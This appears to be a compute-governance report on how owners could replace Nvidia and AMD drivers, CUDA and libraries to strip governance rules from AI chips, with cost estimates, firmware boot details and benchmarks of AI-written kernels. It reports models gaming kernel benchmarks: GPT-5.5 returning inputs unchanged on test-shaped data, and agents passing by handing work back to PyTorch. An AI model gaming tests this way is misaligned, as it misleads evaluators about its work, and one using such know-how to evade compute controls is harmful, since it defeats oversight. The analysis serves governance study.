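Programmers outside Nvidia have written substitutes for much of the company's driver, so an owner who wanted to remove a governance rule from the host computer would not have to start from nothing. NVK replaces the user-level driver, and Nova and nvdriver replace the operating-system module underneath. tinygrad, an open-source AI framework, has its own drivers that can replace both.

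| Driver | What it replaces | What it still needs from the maker | Chips | Speed on AI work, compared with the maker's driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVK | User-level driver and its compiler | Firmware | Nvidia gaming cards since 2012; untested on Hopper | 70 to 92 per cent in a matrix test |
| Nova | Operating-system module | Firmware | Nvidia GPUs since 2018 | None yet, because its support for computing was still to come in December 2025 |
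| nvdriver | Main operating-system module | Firmware, user-level driver and CUDA | Mostly the V100 | About equal at normal clock speeds |
| tinygrad on Nvidia | User-level driver, and on a Mac the module too | Firmware and the NVCC compiler | Ampere and later | Not given in its documentation |
| tinygrad on AMD | User-level driver and module | Firmware | Recent Radeon gaming cards | Not given in its documentation |

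### NVK and the speed of an open driver

NVK belongs to Mesa, the main collection of open graphics drivers for Linux. It implements Vulkan, a public programming interface for graphics and computation, instead of CUDA, so ordinary CUDA programs don't run on it. But some AI programs have a Vulkan version, including llama.cpp, which many people use to run language models on their own computers. NVK has its own compiler, so it doesn't need Nvidia's closed tools to produce machine code. It relies on Nouveau, the volunteers' operating-system module, to start the GPU and load Nvidia's firmware.

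For AI, the most important feature of a driver is how well it lets programs use the GPU's tensor cores, the circuits that multiply small blocks of matrices in one step. *Cooperative Matrix in NVK* (Herbst, 2025) reports a small benchmark of tensor-core use. NVK initially reached 20 per cent of the speed of Nvidia's driver. By the end of September 2025, the public version reached 70 per cent and a development version 92 per cent.

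Two corrections account for most of the improvement. NVK had configured the fast on-chip memory so that only one group of threads could run at a time instead of two, and fixing this doubled the speed. It had also made threads wait until their results were visible to the whole GPU, when only their own group needed them. Fixing that added another 50 per cent. Both problems arose because the developers had misjudged how the hardware worked, not because of a lock, and they needed time and measurements to find this out.

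Running a complete language model is a harder test than one multiplication. In July 2025, shortly after NVK gained basic support for tensor cores, Dave Airlie of Red Hat ran an eight-billion-parameter model through llama.cpp (airlied, 2025, *ramalama/mesa*). He described NVK as "starting from a fair way behind". Reading the prompt is largely matrix multiplication, and for this NVK needed better compiled code and a further Vulkan extension that Nvidia's own driver already supported. Writing the answer involves less multiplication and more waiting between operations. CUDA did well at this stage mostly because it can record a sequence of operations and submit them together. Airlie thought NVK could make up most of the difference.

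NVK's developers have worked mainly on gaming cards. Its documentation, *NVK*, lists Nvidia GPUs from the Kepler generation of 2012 to Ada, plus consumer Blackwell cards. Faith Ekstrand, who leads the project, wrote in *Mesa 25.2 brings new hardware support for Nouveau users* (2025) that support for Hopper was mostly in place in theory, but most of the developers had no Hopper chip to test it on. Someone with many H100s, which are Hopper chips, could test the driver on them and could probably finish the work much faster than the volunteers.

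Consumer Blackwell shows more clearly how long it takes to support a new generation. Ekstrand (2025), in *Nouveau/NVK Update*, credits four people with most of the work. Airlie got a card in March 2025 and Ekstrand in May. A third contributor never got one and worked from the output of a disassembler, a tool that turns machine code back into readable instructions. Blackwell changed the instructions more than any generation since Turing, but NVK passed the official Vulkan tests on it by 1 August.

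Nvidia helped the developers by releasing files that describe the new chip's commands, though not immediately, and by giving them real figures for how long each instruction takes. Before that, they had used cautious estimates from reverse engineering. A company that wanted to discourage substitute drivers could stop providing this information for future chips, but it could not take back what it has already released about older ones.

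TweakTown's *NVIDIA's open-source NVK Vulkan driver gets experimental DLSS support in Mesa 26.2* describes a 2026 feature that lets NVK load compiled CUDA programs from Nvidia. The feature is meant for running DLSS, which uses AI to sharpen the picture in games, and users have to switch it on by hand. The same approach might let an owner run some of Nvidia's finished compute kernels on an open driver, although libraries such as cuBLAS also need host software that NVK does not supply.

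### Nova and the shrinking module

Nova should eventually replace Nouveau as the standard Linux module for recent Nvidia GPUs. Its developers write it in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. Several of them work for Nvidia, including John Hubbard, who presented the project in October 2026 with Danilo Krummrich, a lead developer (Krummrich and Hubbard (2026), in *Nova*).

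Nova covers only GPUs with a GSP, the processor inside the chip that took over much of the driver's work in 2018. The reason, according to Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver*, is that Nouveau's developers had to work out many hardware details for themselves, whereas on newer chips most of those details are in the GSP firmware. Having them there makes a driver much easier to write, but it also makes a rule in the firmware hard to escape.

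One of Nova's two main parts, Nova-Core, starts the GSP and exchanges messages with it. The other will let programs submit graphics and computing tasks. Nova-Core grew from 286 lines of code in May 2025 to 6,872 that December, according to LPC's *Nova Update* (2025). By then it could start Ampere and Ada chips, but its developers still listed graphics and computing among their next steps.

Nova's support for data-centre chips came later. In January 2026 its support for GA100, the A100's chip, was only partial, and nobody had tested the two together (LWN, *gpu: nova-core: add Turing support*, 2026). In March, Hubbard posted the ninth revision of 31 patches for Hopper and Blackwell (*gpu: nova-core: firmware: Hopper/Blackwell support*, 2026). By June, the changes intended for Linux 7.2 included GA100 support and the start-up procedure for Hopper and Blackwell (Larabel, *NVIDIA's Nova Driver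 Continues Being Built Up In Linux 7.2*, 2026). Work for Linux 7.3 again concerned starting the chips, handling firmware and sharing a GPU among virtual machines (Open Source For You, *NVIDIA Nova Driver Gains Linux 7.3 Support*).

Nova is only a partial substitute so far. Nvidia's published module is more complete, and owners can already edit it. Nova would have an advantage if Nvidia stopped publishing its module or made it harder to modify, because other Linux developers could keep developing Nova without the company.

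### Drivers from tinygrad and nvdriver

tinygrad comes from Tiny Corp, the start-up that removed Nvidia's block on direct data exchange between gaming cards. The framework writes its own compute kernels and sends them to the GPU through its own drivers, so it needs neither cuBLAS nor CUDA's user-level driver. On Linux it can keep Nvidia's module and replace only the layers above. tinygrad's *TinyGPU* describes a version for Apple Macs that uses an external GPU connected by a USB4 or Thunderbolt cable. macOS has no Nvidia driver for these cards, so tinygrad has to start the GPU itself. The instructions for Nvidia cards still include installing NVCC, Nvidia's closed compiler.

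tinygrad can replace the whole host driver for AMD cards. tinygrad's *AM Driver* tells users to unload AMD's module first, after which tinygrad alone can run computing tasks on the two latest generations of Radeon gaming cards. tinygrad also bypasses AMD's firmware scheduler and hands work directly to the processor that executes it. But its driver still loads AMD firmware when it resets the GPU.

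tinygrad is small partly because it does so little. AM uses a single queue for computing and another for copying data, and has no graphics functions at all. An AI laboratory could accept this, since it does not need to play games on its accelerators. The harder adjustment is that programs written for CUDA or PyTorch need changes before they can use tinygrad. tinygrad's *Runtimes* describes a way to share data with PyTorch, but its table of hardware for these drivers lists Ampere and Ada GPUs from Nvidia and only gaming generations from AMD.

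The experimental nvdriver, written with the help of AI, avoids that adjustment by keeping Nvidia's user-level software. It imitates Nvidia's main module closely enough that PyTorch, CUDA and NCCL run unchanged (Linuxiac, *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support*, 2026). Its headline gain of more than 20 per cent came from running the V100's memory faster than Nvidia does. At the normal memory speed, it performed about the same as Nvidia's driver (SecurityDog, *NVDRIVER will Nvidias GPU-Sperren knacken und taktet die V100 höher*, 2026). In one test, it was about 3.5 per cent slower at generating text (Langner, *nvdriver*, 2026).

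The project aims to remove Nvidia's restrictions, so it is a fairly direct test of how long a rule in host software would last. Its targets include the licence timer for virtual GPUs, the limit on simultaneous video encoding and the block on data exchange between gaming cards. Some of this is still largely undelivered. InsiderLLM's *nvdriver Unlocks What NVIDIA Kept From You?*, based on a reading of the code, found that the part for unlocking mining cards was just a list of approved models, and that the developers had verified only V100s. SecurityDog counted tests on three newer cards.

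### The firmware that every driver loads

All of these drivers depend on Nvidia's signed firmware, including on chips too old to have a GSP. In the patch series *gpu: nova-core: process and prepare more firmwares to boot GSP*, Courbot, an Nvidia engineer, explains how Nova starts an Ampere chip:

1. Nova reads a small program called Booter from the host's disk, asks the chip which signature it expects and inserts that signature into the file.
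2. It loads Booter onto a security processor in the GPU. Only code with Nvidia's highest level of signature has permission to load anything onto the GSP.
3. Booter places another loader on the GSP.
4. That loader checks the main GSP firmware and starts it.

Nova loads and starts Nvidia's signed programs, and those programs control what happens next. The same is true on Hopper and Blackwell, although the procedure is different. If the GSP firmware contained an offline licence check, Nova would start that check along with the rest of the firmware.

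Owners can get the firmware easily. Nvidia's engineers extract the GSP firmware file for Linux from the company's ordinary driver package, as Phoronix reported, so anyone with the package also has the firmware. A substitute driver can also keep using an old firmware release. *Merge tag 'topic/drm-next-nouveau-r570-2025-05-19-1'* (Airlie, 2025) added Hopper and Blackwell support to Nouveau using firmware from release 570.144. Courbot chose the same release for Nova and planned to move to a newer one later. Unless rollback protection blocked that release, driver code written for it would let an owner avoid any check added later.

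A100 owners may have another way around the GSP. Nvidia has an open driver called nvgpu, which it uses mainly for the small computers in cars and robots. threedots.ovh reports that nvgpu supports GA100, the A100's chip, and does not need the GSP. However, nvgpu loads other signed firmware, which Nvidia does not distribute for standalone GPUs such as the A100. An owner might use nvgpu to avoid a check in the GSP firmware, but not a check in the firmware that nvgpu needs.

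### What a small team managed with Apple's GPU

Apple has given outside developers much less help than Nvidia has. It lets Mac owners start another operating system but has published no manual for the GPU. Asahi Linux is a largely volunteer project to run Linux on Macs with Apple's own processors, which went on sale in late 2020. Alyssa Rosenzweig, a graphics programmer, began working out the GPU's instruction set in early 2021, and a developer known as Asahi Lina wrote the operating-system module in 2022. The project released its first public GPU driver in December 2022. By June 2024 it also had a Vulkan driver that passed the official tests. Rosenzweig had adapted that driver from NVK in about a month.

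Two people did most of the work, with help from others, over about three and a half years. Allowing for part-time work and people who joined later, that is perhaps five to eight years of one engineer's time. At an assumed $500,000 a year for salary, equipment and overheads, the work would have cost a company $2.5 million to $4 million.

Like Nvidia's imitators, the Asahi project did not replace the maker's firmware. Apple's firmware runs on a processor in the GPU and manages the chip, and Asahi's driver exchanges messages with it. Much of Lina's work was working out the format of those messages, which changes between firmware versions.

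Keeping a driver up to date takes more work. Larabel noted in June 2026 that Asahi's driver for Apple GPUs was still not part of standard Linux, more than three years after its first release. Asahi's developers therefore have to adapt it themselves as Linux changes. A cluster operator could avoid much of this work by not updating Linux or the driver.

The Asahi team's effort is a useful lower estimate of the work needed to replace an AI accelerator's driver. The team had no documentation, but its job was simpler because it was writing a graphics driver for one chip in one computer, whose owner could restart it after a crash. Someone replacing the driver on an H100 could read Nvidia's published module, NVK's compiler and years of notes from Nouveau, but their driver would have to run the chips at close to full speed and let thousands of them communicate reliably.

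### AMD's open driver and closed firmware

An owner of AMD accelerators could skip much of this work. AMD's operating-system module is part of standard Linux, and most of ROCm, its counterpart to CUDA, is open source, including the compiler and the main libraries. An owner could therefore edit a governance rule out of any of these layers. The Linux kernel's *GPU Driver Documentation* describes how the module queues jobs, connects GPUs to one another and handles hardware faults. An Nvidia owner would have to piece this information together from several sources.

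AMD's firmware remains closed. It manages power and security and schedules work, and both AMD's Instinct data-centre accelerators and its gaming cards need it. Recent AMD chips also check firmware signatures. AMD's openness therefore makes rules in host software easier to remove than on Nvidia's chips, but probably makes little difference to a rule in firmware.

The Linux documentation also has a page on a "Peak Tops Limiter" for AMD's GPUs. Judging by its name, the limiter caps how many trillion operations a chip performs each second. Governance researchers would want to know whether the open module or the firmware enforces the cap.

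Outsiders may be unable to maintain software even when its code is open source. Airlie complained that some of the makers' published AI software is "insurmountable for anyone to support or fix outside the vendor". He preferred simpler software built on Vulkan, and his test on an AMD gaming card gave this some support. An open Vulkan driver called radv, which people outside AMD started, generated text faster than AMD's ROCm but read the prompt more slowly. An owner who had lost AMD's help might do better with a small driver for a few tasks than with all of ROCm.

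### What is missing for large training runs

Most tests of substitute drivers involve a single GPU. In the largest test reported for nvdriver, one server with eight V100s passed all 77 of the project's CUDA tests (OpenNET's *Первый выпуск nvdriver, написанного на Rust драйвера для GPU NVIDIA* (2026)). A large training cluster contains thousands of servers, so a substitute driver has to do several jobs that this test barely covered.

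A replacement driver has to manage the connections between GPUs. With nvdriver, two V100s exchanged data over NVLink at 84.5 per cent of the speed they reached with Nvidia's driver. The effect on training depends on how much time a run spends waiting for data. If nothing else can happen during communication, the slower link lengthens a training step by 3.7 per cent when communication takes up 20 per cent of the step, and by 9 per cent when it takes up half.

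The V100s in the test were of a type that normally connect to each other directly, without NVLink switches, so the result is weak evidence about newer servers that need Nvidia's Fabric Manager. An owner might keep using an old version of Fabric Manager, but it communicates with the GPUs through Nvidia's driver, and a substitute driver would have to imitate every function that Fabric Manager uses.

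Collective communication is easier for a substitute that keeps CUDA. NCCL, Nvidia's library for this, is a CUDA program, so it runs on nvdriver but not on NVK or tinygrad. Anyone using either of those would have to adapt NCCL's public source code or write another library, then tune it for the cluster's network. Fast training also requires network cards to read GPU memory directly instead of through the host. nvdriver supports this, but a test on one server cannot show how well it works across a network of thousands of servers.

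tinygrad's AMD driver has a limit of its own. All the GPUs it controls in a machine share one range of memory addresses, covering at most 512 gigabytes. That is plenty for a few gaming cards. A server with eight of AMD's MI300X accelerators has 1,536 gigabytes of GPU memory, three times as much as the driver could address. A skilled programmer could probably raise the limit, but it is typical of the simplifications that an operator would have to find and remove.

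Fault handling is perhaps the least visible gap between a replacement driver and the maker's. A cluster's driver has to notice failing memory, report which GPU is affected and take it out of service without stopping the others. It also has to avoid causing faults. Langner described a V100 owner who got crashes and unusable results from nvdriver at the higher memory speed, though the card ran properly at the normal speed. In a training run, wrong results can be worse than a crash, because the GPUs average their results after each step and one faulty chip can spread errors to every copy of the model before anyone notices.

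Few open-source developers currently have the experience to fix all this. Ekstrand named three developers who maintained Nouveau's module in September 2025, none of them full-time, and said the project was "barely keeping the lights on". A rich operator hiring its own team would need specialists in networks and large-scale testing as well as driver programmers. It also could not test the driver properly without taking part of the cluster out of normal use.

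### The cost per chip

The cost of a replacement has two main parts. Slower software wastes some of the money the owner spent on each chip, and the owner also has to pay the engineers:

**Cost per chip = (share of speed lost × price of a chip) + (engineering cost ÷ number of chips)**

Suppose an owner has 10,000 chips that cost $30,000 each. A substitute driver makes the chips 20 per cent slower and costs $30 million to engineer, enough to employ 60 people for a year at $500,000 each. The lost speed is worth $6,000 per chip and the engineering costs another $3,000, for a total of $9,000. With 100,000 chips, the engineering cost falls to $300 per chip and the total to $6,300.

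Reported figures can replace some of these assumptions. Chinese traders' 2025 asking price for a server with eight B200s works out at about $52,500 per GPU, including its share of the server. The last three rows of the table base lost speed on the results for NVK's public version, NVK's development version and nvdriver. The nvdriver row assumes only $3 million of engineering, because nvdriver keeps most of Nvidia's software.

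| Number of chips | Price per chip | Speed lost | Engineering | Cost per chip | Share of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $30,000 | 20% | $30 million | $36,000 | 120% |
| 10,000 | $30,000 | 20% | $30 million | $9,000 | 30% |
| 100,000 | $30,000 | 20% | $30 million | $6,300 | 21% |
| 10,000 | $52,500 | 30% | $30 million | $18,750 | 36% |
| 10,000 | $52,500 | 8% | $30 million | $7,200 | 14% |
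| 10,000 | $52,500 | 3.5% | $3 million | About $2,140 | 4% |

The last three rows are rough estimates, since nobody measured these losses on a B200. NVK's figures cover only matrix multiplication, and nvdriver's figure comes from generating text on one V100. A large training run would probably lose more, particularly at first.

Small owners cannot sensibly pay for a complete replacement themselves. At $30,000 a chip and a 20 per cent loss of speed, the replacement costs more than the hardware for anyone with fewer than 1,250 chips. They can wait for someone else to publish a driver, which reduces their engineering cost to almost nothing. Large owners can pay for their own driver and for improvements to it. Every 1 per cent of speed recovered on 100,000 chips at $30,000 each is worth $30 million, as much as the entire original engineering budget. A larger cluster therefore gives its owner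 more reason to reduce the percentage of speed lost, though that percentage does not shrink automatically as the cluster grows.

The formula leaves out the power that slow chips waste, as well as delay. If chips with a useful life of four years stand idle for six months while engineers write the driver, the owner loses another eighth of their value, or $3,750 on a $30,000 chip. An owner who can keep using the official driver in the meantime avoids this loss but remains subject to the governance rule until the replacement is ready.

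Replacing the whole driver is also the way to remove a rule from host software that takes the most work. One programmer may be able to delete a rule from Nvidia's published module in a few days, with no loss of speed, and even altering the closed user-level driver may take less work than replacing it. The larger figures apply when an owner cannot get, modify or trust the official software.

Spending on a new driver doesn't help if signed firmware stops the chip. The owner then loses the full $30,000 per chip, or $300 million on 10,000 chips. The owner would do better to spend the money on finding a flaw in the firmware or loading an older version that has no check.

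## How far do open compilers and AI-written code remove the need for CUDA?

A driver sends work to the chip, but someone also has to supply the compute kernels that do the work. On Nvidia's chips, most kernels come from CUDA's libraries or pass through its compiler. The chip does not check CUDA's signature, so an owner can technically replace any part of CUDA. Until recently few people tried, because CUDA does so much that a substitute has to match.

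### Why CUDA has been hard to leave

Nvidia introduced CUDA in 2007 and has tuned its libraries for each new chip generation. A fast matrix multiplication has to move numbers through several kinds of memory so that the arithmetic circuits rarely sit idle. The best way to do this varies by case, which is why cuBLAS, Nvidia's linear algebra library, contains so many compute kernels. A developer writing a substitute may match it on one common case fairly soon, but then has to repeat the work for hundreds of others.

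A substitute compiler has to produce machine code, called SASS, that Nvidia does not document. PTX, the assembly language Nvidia does document, is only a rough guide to SASS. For example, PTX's instruction for an approximate sine becomes a multiplication followed by a special sine instruction in the hardware (*SFU-Sim*, 2026). The machine code also has to specify how long the chip waits for some results. If the compiler gets a wait time wrong, the program may return wrong numbers without an error message.

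Existing programs written for CUDA are another obstacle. Meta uses a mixture of Nvidia chips, AMD chips and its own design, partly to avoid depending on one supplier, but *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes a long history of Nvidia-specific work that makes this harder. Poor software can also put buyers off a rival chip. According to SemiAnalysis' *Can AMD break the CUDA moat*, Microsoft dropped AMD in 2023 after one generation because of unreliable memory and poor software, though it now plans to use AMD's newest accelerators.

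### Portability and independence

People often describe any way around CUDA as an escape from Nvidia. This can mean portability, where a program written for Nvidia's chips can run on another maker's, or independence, where a governed chip can run without its maker's software.

Portability helps a company that is choosing its next chips, but it doesn't help someone who already has 10,000 H100s and wants to remove a governance rule from them. That owner needs independence from Nvidia's software, and their existing programs are less of an obstacle because they already suit the hardware. Most well-known alternatives to CUDA provide portability, and some provide no independence.

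### Compilers that start from Python

Triton, which OpenAI released in 2021, lets a programmer describe a compute kernel in a language based on Python, one block of data at a time. The compiler decides how to divide each block among the chip's threads and when to move data into fast memory, which a CUDA programmer has to plan by hand. On an Nvidia chip, a Triton program then goes through four steps:

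1. Triton's own compiler optimises the program.
2. LLVM, an open-source compiler toolkit, turns the result into PTX.
3. Nvidia's closed assembler, ptxas, turns the PTX into machine code.
4. Nvidia's user-level driver loads the machine code and starts it on the chip.

When Triton compiles for an AMD chip, LLVM produces the machine code, so the whole compiler is open. This makes Triton quite portable, but on Nvidia's chips it still relies on Nvidia for the last two steps.

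That reliance gives Nvidia only limited leverage. Triton comes with a copy of ptxas that works offline and needs no licence key. Nvidia could refuse to supply a new version for a future chip, but an H100 owner could still use an old ptxas and an old driver to run new compute kernels for new models.

PyTorch's compiler takes an ordinary PyTorch model, combines neighbouring operations and writes Triton kernels for them. By default it uses Nvidia's cuBLAS library for most large matrix multiplications, so a model compiled this way usually needs more of Nvidia's software than a program written only in Triton.

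TileLang, an open-source language from research at Peking University, gives programmers more control over where data goes. For Nvidia's chips, it generates CUDA source code and normally passes it to NVCC, Nvidia's compiler. Programmers don't have to write CUDA by hand, but they still depend on nearly all of that compiler. TileLang can also generate code for AMD's chips.

### Converting and translating CUDA programs

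HIP is AMD's programming language for GPUs. It resembles CUDA so closely that a tool called HIPIFY can do much of the conversion by changing names. For example, `cudaMalloc`, the function that reserves GPU memory, becomes `hipMalloc`. Programmers still have to rework anything that assumes Nvidia's hardware, such as embedded PTX or code that expects threads to run in groups of 32 (AMD's data-centre chips use groups of 64). HIP programs can run on Nvidia's chips too, but only by calling CUDA, so HIP doesn't remove the need for CUDA on those chips.

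Converting a CUDA program requires its source code, which users of commercial programs may not have. ZLUDA, an open-source project, instead runs unmodified CUDA programs on AMD's gaming GPUs. It can do this because NVCC always leaves PTX in the finished program (*Guardian*, 2024). ZLUDA compiles that PTX for the AMD chip and supplies its own version of the CUDA driver library.

ZLUDA's developers say in their FAQ that they are unlikely to support Nvidia GPUs, because owners of those GPUs can use the original CUDA. This is true of nearly all owners, but not of one who has lost access to CUDA or no longer trusts it.

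ZLUDA also has few resources. It has lost its commercial funding again and is once more a hobby for its developer, Andrzej Janik, according to Tom's Hardware's *CUDA emulator for AMD GPUs Zluda loses funding with v6 release*. Still, one developer used it in 2026 to get several CUDA libraries running on a gaming Radeon under Windows (Tom's Hardware's *Solo dev enables running CUDA on AMD hardware in Windows*).

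### The licence clause on translation

NVIDIA's *EULA* (2026), the licence for CUDA, lets developers build applications "only for use in systems with NVIDIA GPUs". It also forbids them to reverse engineer or disassemble the output of CUDA's tools to translate it for another maker's hardware. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Halts The Use of CUDA On Other Platforms* dates the translation ban in the online licence to 2021. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* reports that the ban also appears in the licence file installed with CUDA 11.6 and later, and suggests that its targets were ZLUDA and some Chinese GPU makers.

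ZLUDA translates PTX produced by Nvidia's compiler, so the clause seems to cover what it does, at least for people who have accepted the licence. Programmers who convert their own source code with HIPIFY, or rewrite it in Triton, are not translating that compiler's output.

The translation clause does not cover replacing Nvidia's software on an Nvidia chip either, because it mentions only non-Nvidia platforms. It therefore protects Nvidia's chip sales against rivals but does almost nothing to keep governed chips on Nvidia's software. A separate term forbids users to reverse engineer CUDA itself.

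A less noticed term in the CUDA licence, which could matter more for governance, lets NVIDIA end the licence if it decides to stop providing CUDA in a country. Users there would then have to stop using CUDA and destroy their copies. A multinational company would probably comply, but a smuggler could ignore this term as easily as those in the driver licence.

### Replacing CUDA on an Nvidia chip

Some tools aim at independence from CUDA, or at least contribute to it. cuAssembler, an unofficial open-source assembler, lets programmers write SASS directly. *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy of Modern NVIDIA GPUs for Accurate Simulation* (2026) describes how researchers used it to measure the H100, the gaming RTX 4090, and the A800 and H20, two of Nvidia's reduced chips for China. They still used CUDA 12.8 alongside it. With an assembler, programmers must also choose every instruction themselves,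 which is most of the work a good compiler would do for them.

A far more complete replacement appeared in October 2026. Stapleton (2026), in *Reverse Engineering the CUDA Software Stack*, describes CUDA++, which one engineer built by directing AI coding agents. It runs on the DGX Spark, a desktop computer with a small Blackwell chip called the GB10. When it runs, it uses no Nvidia compiler, library or user-level driver. The work had three parts:

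- **The driver.** A program of about 900 lines takes over the jobs of Nvidia's user-level driver, such as reserving memory and submitting work. Its design follows the public header files of Nvidia's open module.
- **The machine code.** The project compiled small test programs with Nvidia's compiler to see how it encoded each instruction. It combined this with information from Mesa's open compiler and with experiments on the chip.
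- **Starting the kernels.** CUDA++ sends the chip its commands in the same order as NVK, the open Vulkan driver.

The first compute kernel ran on 26 September. Twenty-five days later, CUDA++ served a language model with 35 billion parameters, and the model's output exactly matched a reference calculation on the host. In between, the project checked nine mathematical functions on all 4.3 billion possible 32-bit inputs. The chip read memory at 195 gigabytes per second, about 71 per cent of the 273 Nvidia advertises for the machine.

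Running CUDA++ on one desktop computer does not show that it would work on a training cluster. Nvidia's data-centre chips have different tensor-core instructions, and CUDA++ has not had to coordinate thousands of GPUs. Stapleton also publishes a list of what the project has yet to prove. But a single engineer with AI agents replaced the host software that Nvidia has kept closed, and did so in weeks. CUDA++ still uses Nvidia's open module, which the project is trying to replace, and the GSP firmware, which it cannot replace because the chip verifies the firmware's signature.

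| Tool | Portability to another maker's chip | Independence on a governed Nvidia chip |
|---|---|---|
| Triton | Yes | Partial: needs ptxas and Nvidia's driver |
| PyTorch's compiler | Yes | Partial: the same, and usually cuBLAS |
| TileLang | Yes | Little: normally needs NVCC and Nvidia's driver |
| HIP | Yes, to AMD | None: calls CUDA on Nvidia's chips |
| ZLUDA | Yes, to AMD | None |
| cuAssembler | No | Partial: replaces ptxas only |
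| CUDA++ | No | Nearly complete on the host of one small machine; needs Nvidia's module and firmware |

### How good are AI-written compute kernels?

CUDA++ needed its own compute kernels, and a full substitute for Nvidia's libraries would need many more. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether AI models can write these kernels. Kernels suit automatic testing because a program can check their answers and measure their speed.

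*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) assembled 250 PyTorch programs and asked models to write faster versions. A version counted as a success only if it gave correct results and beat PyTorch by a chosen margin. On a first attempt, the best of the early 2025 models beat PyTorch on only 12 per cent of single operations, 36 per cent of short sequences of operations and 12 per cent of whole networks, according to a summary in *AutoSci* (2026). Ten rounds of feedback raised the figure for short sequences to 72 per cent.

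Later models scored much higher, but some of the gain came from exploiting the test. One task asked for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The test inputs were all positive, so GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged whenever the data had the test's shape. The kernel passed, with an apparent speedup of 374 times.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, closed this loophole by adding hidden tests with negative, larger and smaller inputs. They also let PyTorch use the chip's tensor cores for ordinary 32-bit multiplications, which takes one line of code and can make them up to eight times faster. With both corrections, GPT-5.5's average fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's speed to 0.88. The fairer comparison with PyTorch affected 21 per cent of the problems and the hidden tests about 12 per cent. GPT-5.5 was still the best of the seven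 models tested:

| Type of task | Correct | Faster than PyTorch | Average speed, PyTorch = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operation | 99% | 52% | 0.90 |
| Sequence of operations | 99% | 65% | 0.85 |
| Whole network | 96% | 32% | 0.92 |

An average of 0.88 would be rather good for an owner who has lost Nvidia's libraries, because work would take only about 14 per cent longer, but it is disappointing for a company that wants to speed up its models. The figure doesn't strictly measure independence from Nvidia, because a generated kernel can itself call cuBLAS, an Nvidia library. It may also understate what AI can do, because in May 2026 each model had five independent attempts at a problem, with no chance to run its code and improve it.

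Tests based on real services are much less encouraging. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) drew its tasks from records of models in use, gave more weight to operations that took more time, and compared each kernel with the hardware's theoretical top speed. The best of six coding agents scored 10.7 per cent of that maximum, and none matched the kernels already in service. Some agents also passed tests by handing the work back to PyTorch, which would be useless to somebody trying to do without the existing libraries. Qwen3.7-Max was correct on 84.8 per cent of tasks but used FlyDSL, the AMD kernel language it was supposed to write in, on only 43.8 per cent.

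*FastKernels* (2026) tested AI-written kernels in complete models. Five agents produced kernels that ran 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast as the originals in isolation, but the complete models sped up by at most 25 per cent. Some of this difference is arithmetic, because making an operation 6.6 times as fast speeds up the whole program by only about 20 per cent if that operation takes a fifth of the running time. Reliability was a bigger problem, since only a fifth of the winning sets of kernels ran correctly without changes.

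*FastKernels* also suggests how large a substitute library would have to be. Its 384 tasks cover enough kernels to rebuild 472 of the 499 model designs in Transformers, a widely used open-source collection. A professional team could manage a few hundred kernels, even though each may need several versions for different sizes and chips.

Meta has reported better results from its own system. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes an agent that searches through many versions of a kernel and consults stored information about the hardware. The agent produced correct code for all 480 combinations of operation and chip that Meta tried, made production workloads run 1.25 to 17 times faster, and cut development time from weeks to hours. Meta chose the workloads and could supply its own documentation, which probably explains some of the difference from the public benchmarks. AMD's *GEAK V3* describes a similar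 agent for improving kernels on AMD chips.

Even slow kernels can be valuable if they supply a missing operation. At Meta, a single missing operation could force engineers to run part of a model on other machines, which added 10 to 20 milliseconds of network delay. An owner with a frozen stack faces the same problem when a new model needs an operation that the old libraries lack.

### AI agents that move whole systems

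In the best-known case of an AI agent replacing CUDA work, Claude got an Anthropic model running on AMD chips. AMD announced that Anthropic, which had already used the older MI355X, agreed in July 2026 to use up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's new accelerators. Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of computing, said at an AMD event that to evaluate the hardware, one engineer connected a rack of MI355X chips to Claude and told it to get the machine working (Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era*). The engineer left it running over the weekend. By Monday, Anthropic had one of its leading models running on the chips and a chart of the model's speed rising over those days, according to Li Dan (李丹) in *一周末打通AMD全套适配*.

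Anthropic later said that Claude Mythos Preview finished onboarding work for AMD's MI355X in about three days that might otherwise have taken up to 12 months, and that it wrote almost all of the compute kernels itself (Downing 2026, *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*). The three days covered only one model's prompt processing, the stage at which it reads its input. Generating answers, serving many users and training would all have needed more work.

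Li argues that CUDA's real barrier was the cost of the engineers needed to leave it, which cheap AI labour directly reduces. This seems right for portability, but AMD's chips were an unusually easy target because an agent can read and modify AMD's open software, as SemiAnalysis also points out. On an Nvidia chip, an agent can read the open kernel module and Mesa, but not the source code for cuBLAS or ptxas.

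Agents can also work without a program's source code. *VortexSynth* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds CUDA workloads for Vortex, an open GPU design for research. The system checks that the new kernels give the same output as the old ones and adjusts them to behave similarly on the chip. All 26 of its test kernels, taken from robotics models, passed. Because the system reproduces what a program computes, it may avoid the translation that Nvidia's licence forbids, though nobody seems to have tested this in court.

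These successes are individual projects, and failed projects get less publicity. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides a broader measure by tracking how often coding agents finished the company's own research tasks without human help. Between August and mid-October 2026, the agents succeeded on an estimated 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models, compared with 79 per cent for monitoring training runs (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026)).

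Code for serving models is close to what an owner would need to replace CUDA's libraries, so agents probably still need skilled supervision for this work. But the share of tasks that agents finish alone could rise quickly. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, it rose from 13 per cent in March to 35 per cent in October, although OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated.

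### What cheaper software labour changes

The earlier estimate for replacing a driver put engineering at $30 million and lost speed at 20 per cent, for chips costing $30,000 each. Suppose AI agents cut the engineering cost to $3 million, and the speed of the result stays the same:

| Number of chips | Cost per chip at $30 million | Cost per chip at $3 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $36,000 | $9,000 |
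| 10,000 | $9,000 | $6,300 |
| 100,000 | $6,300 | $6,030 |

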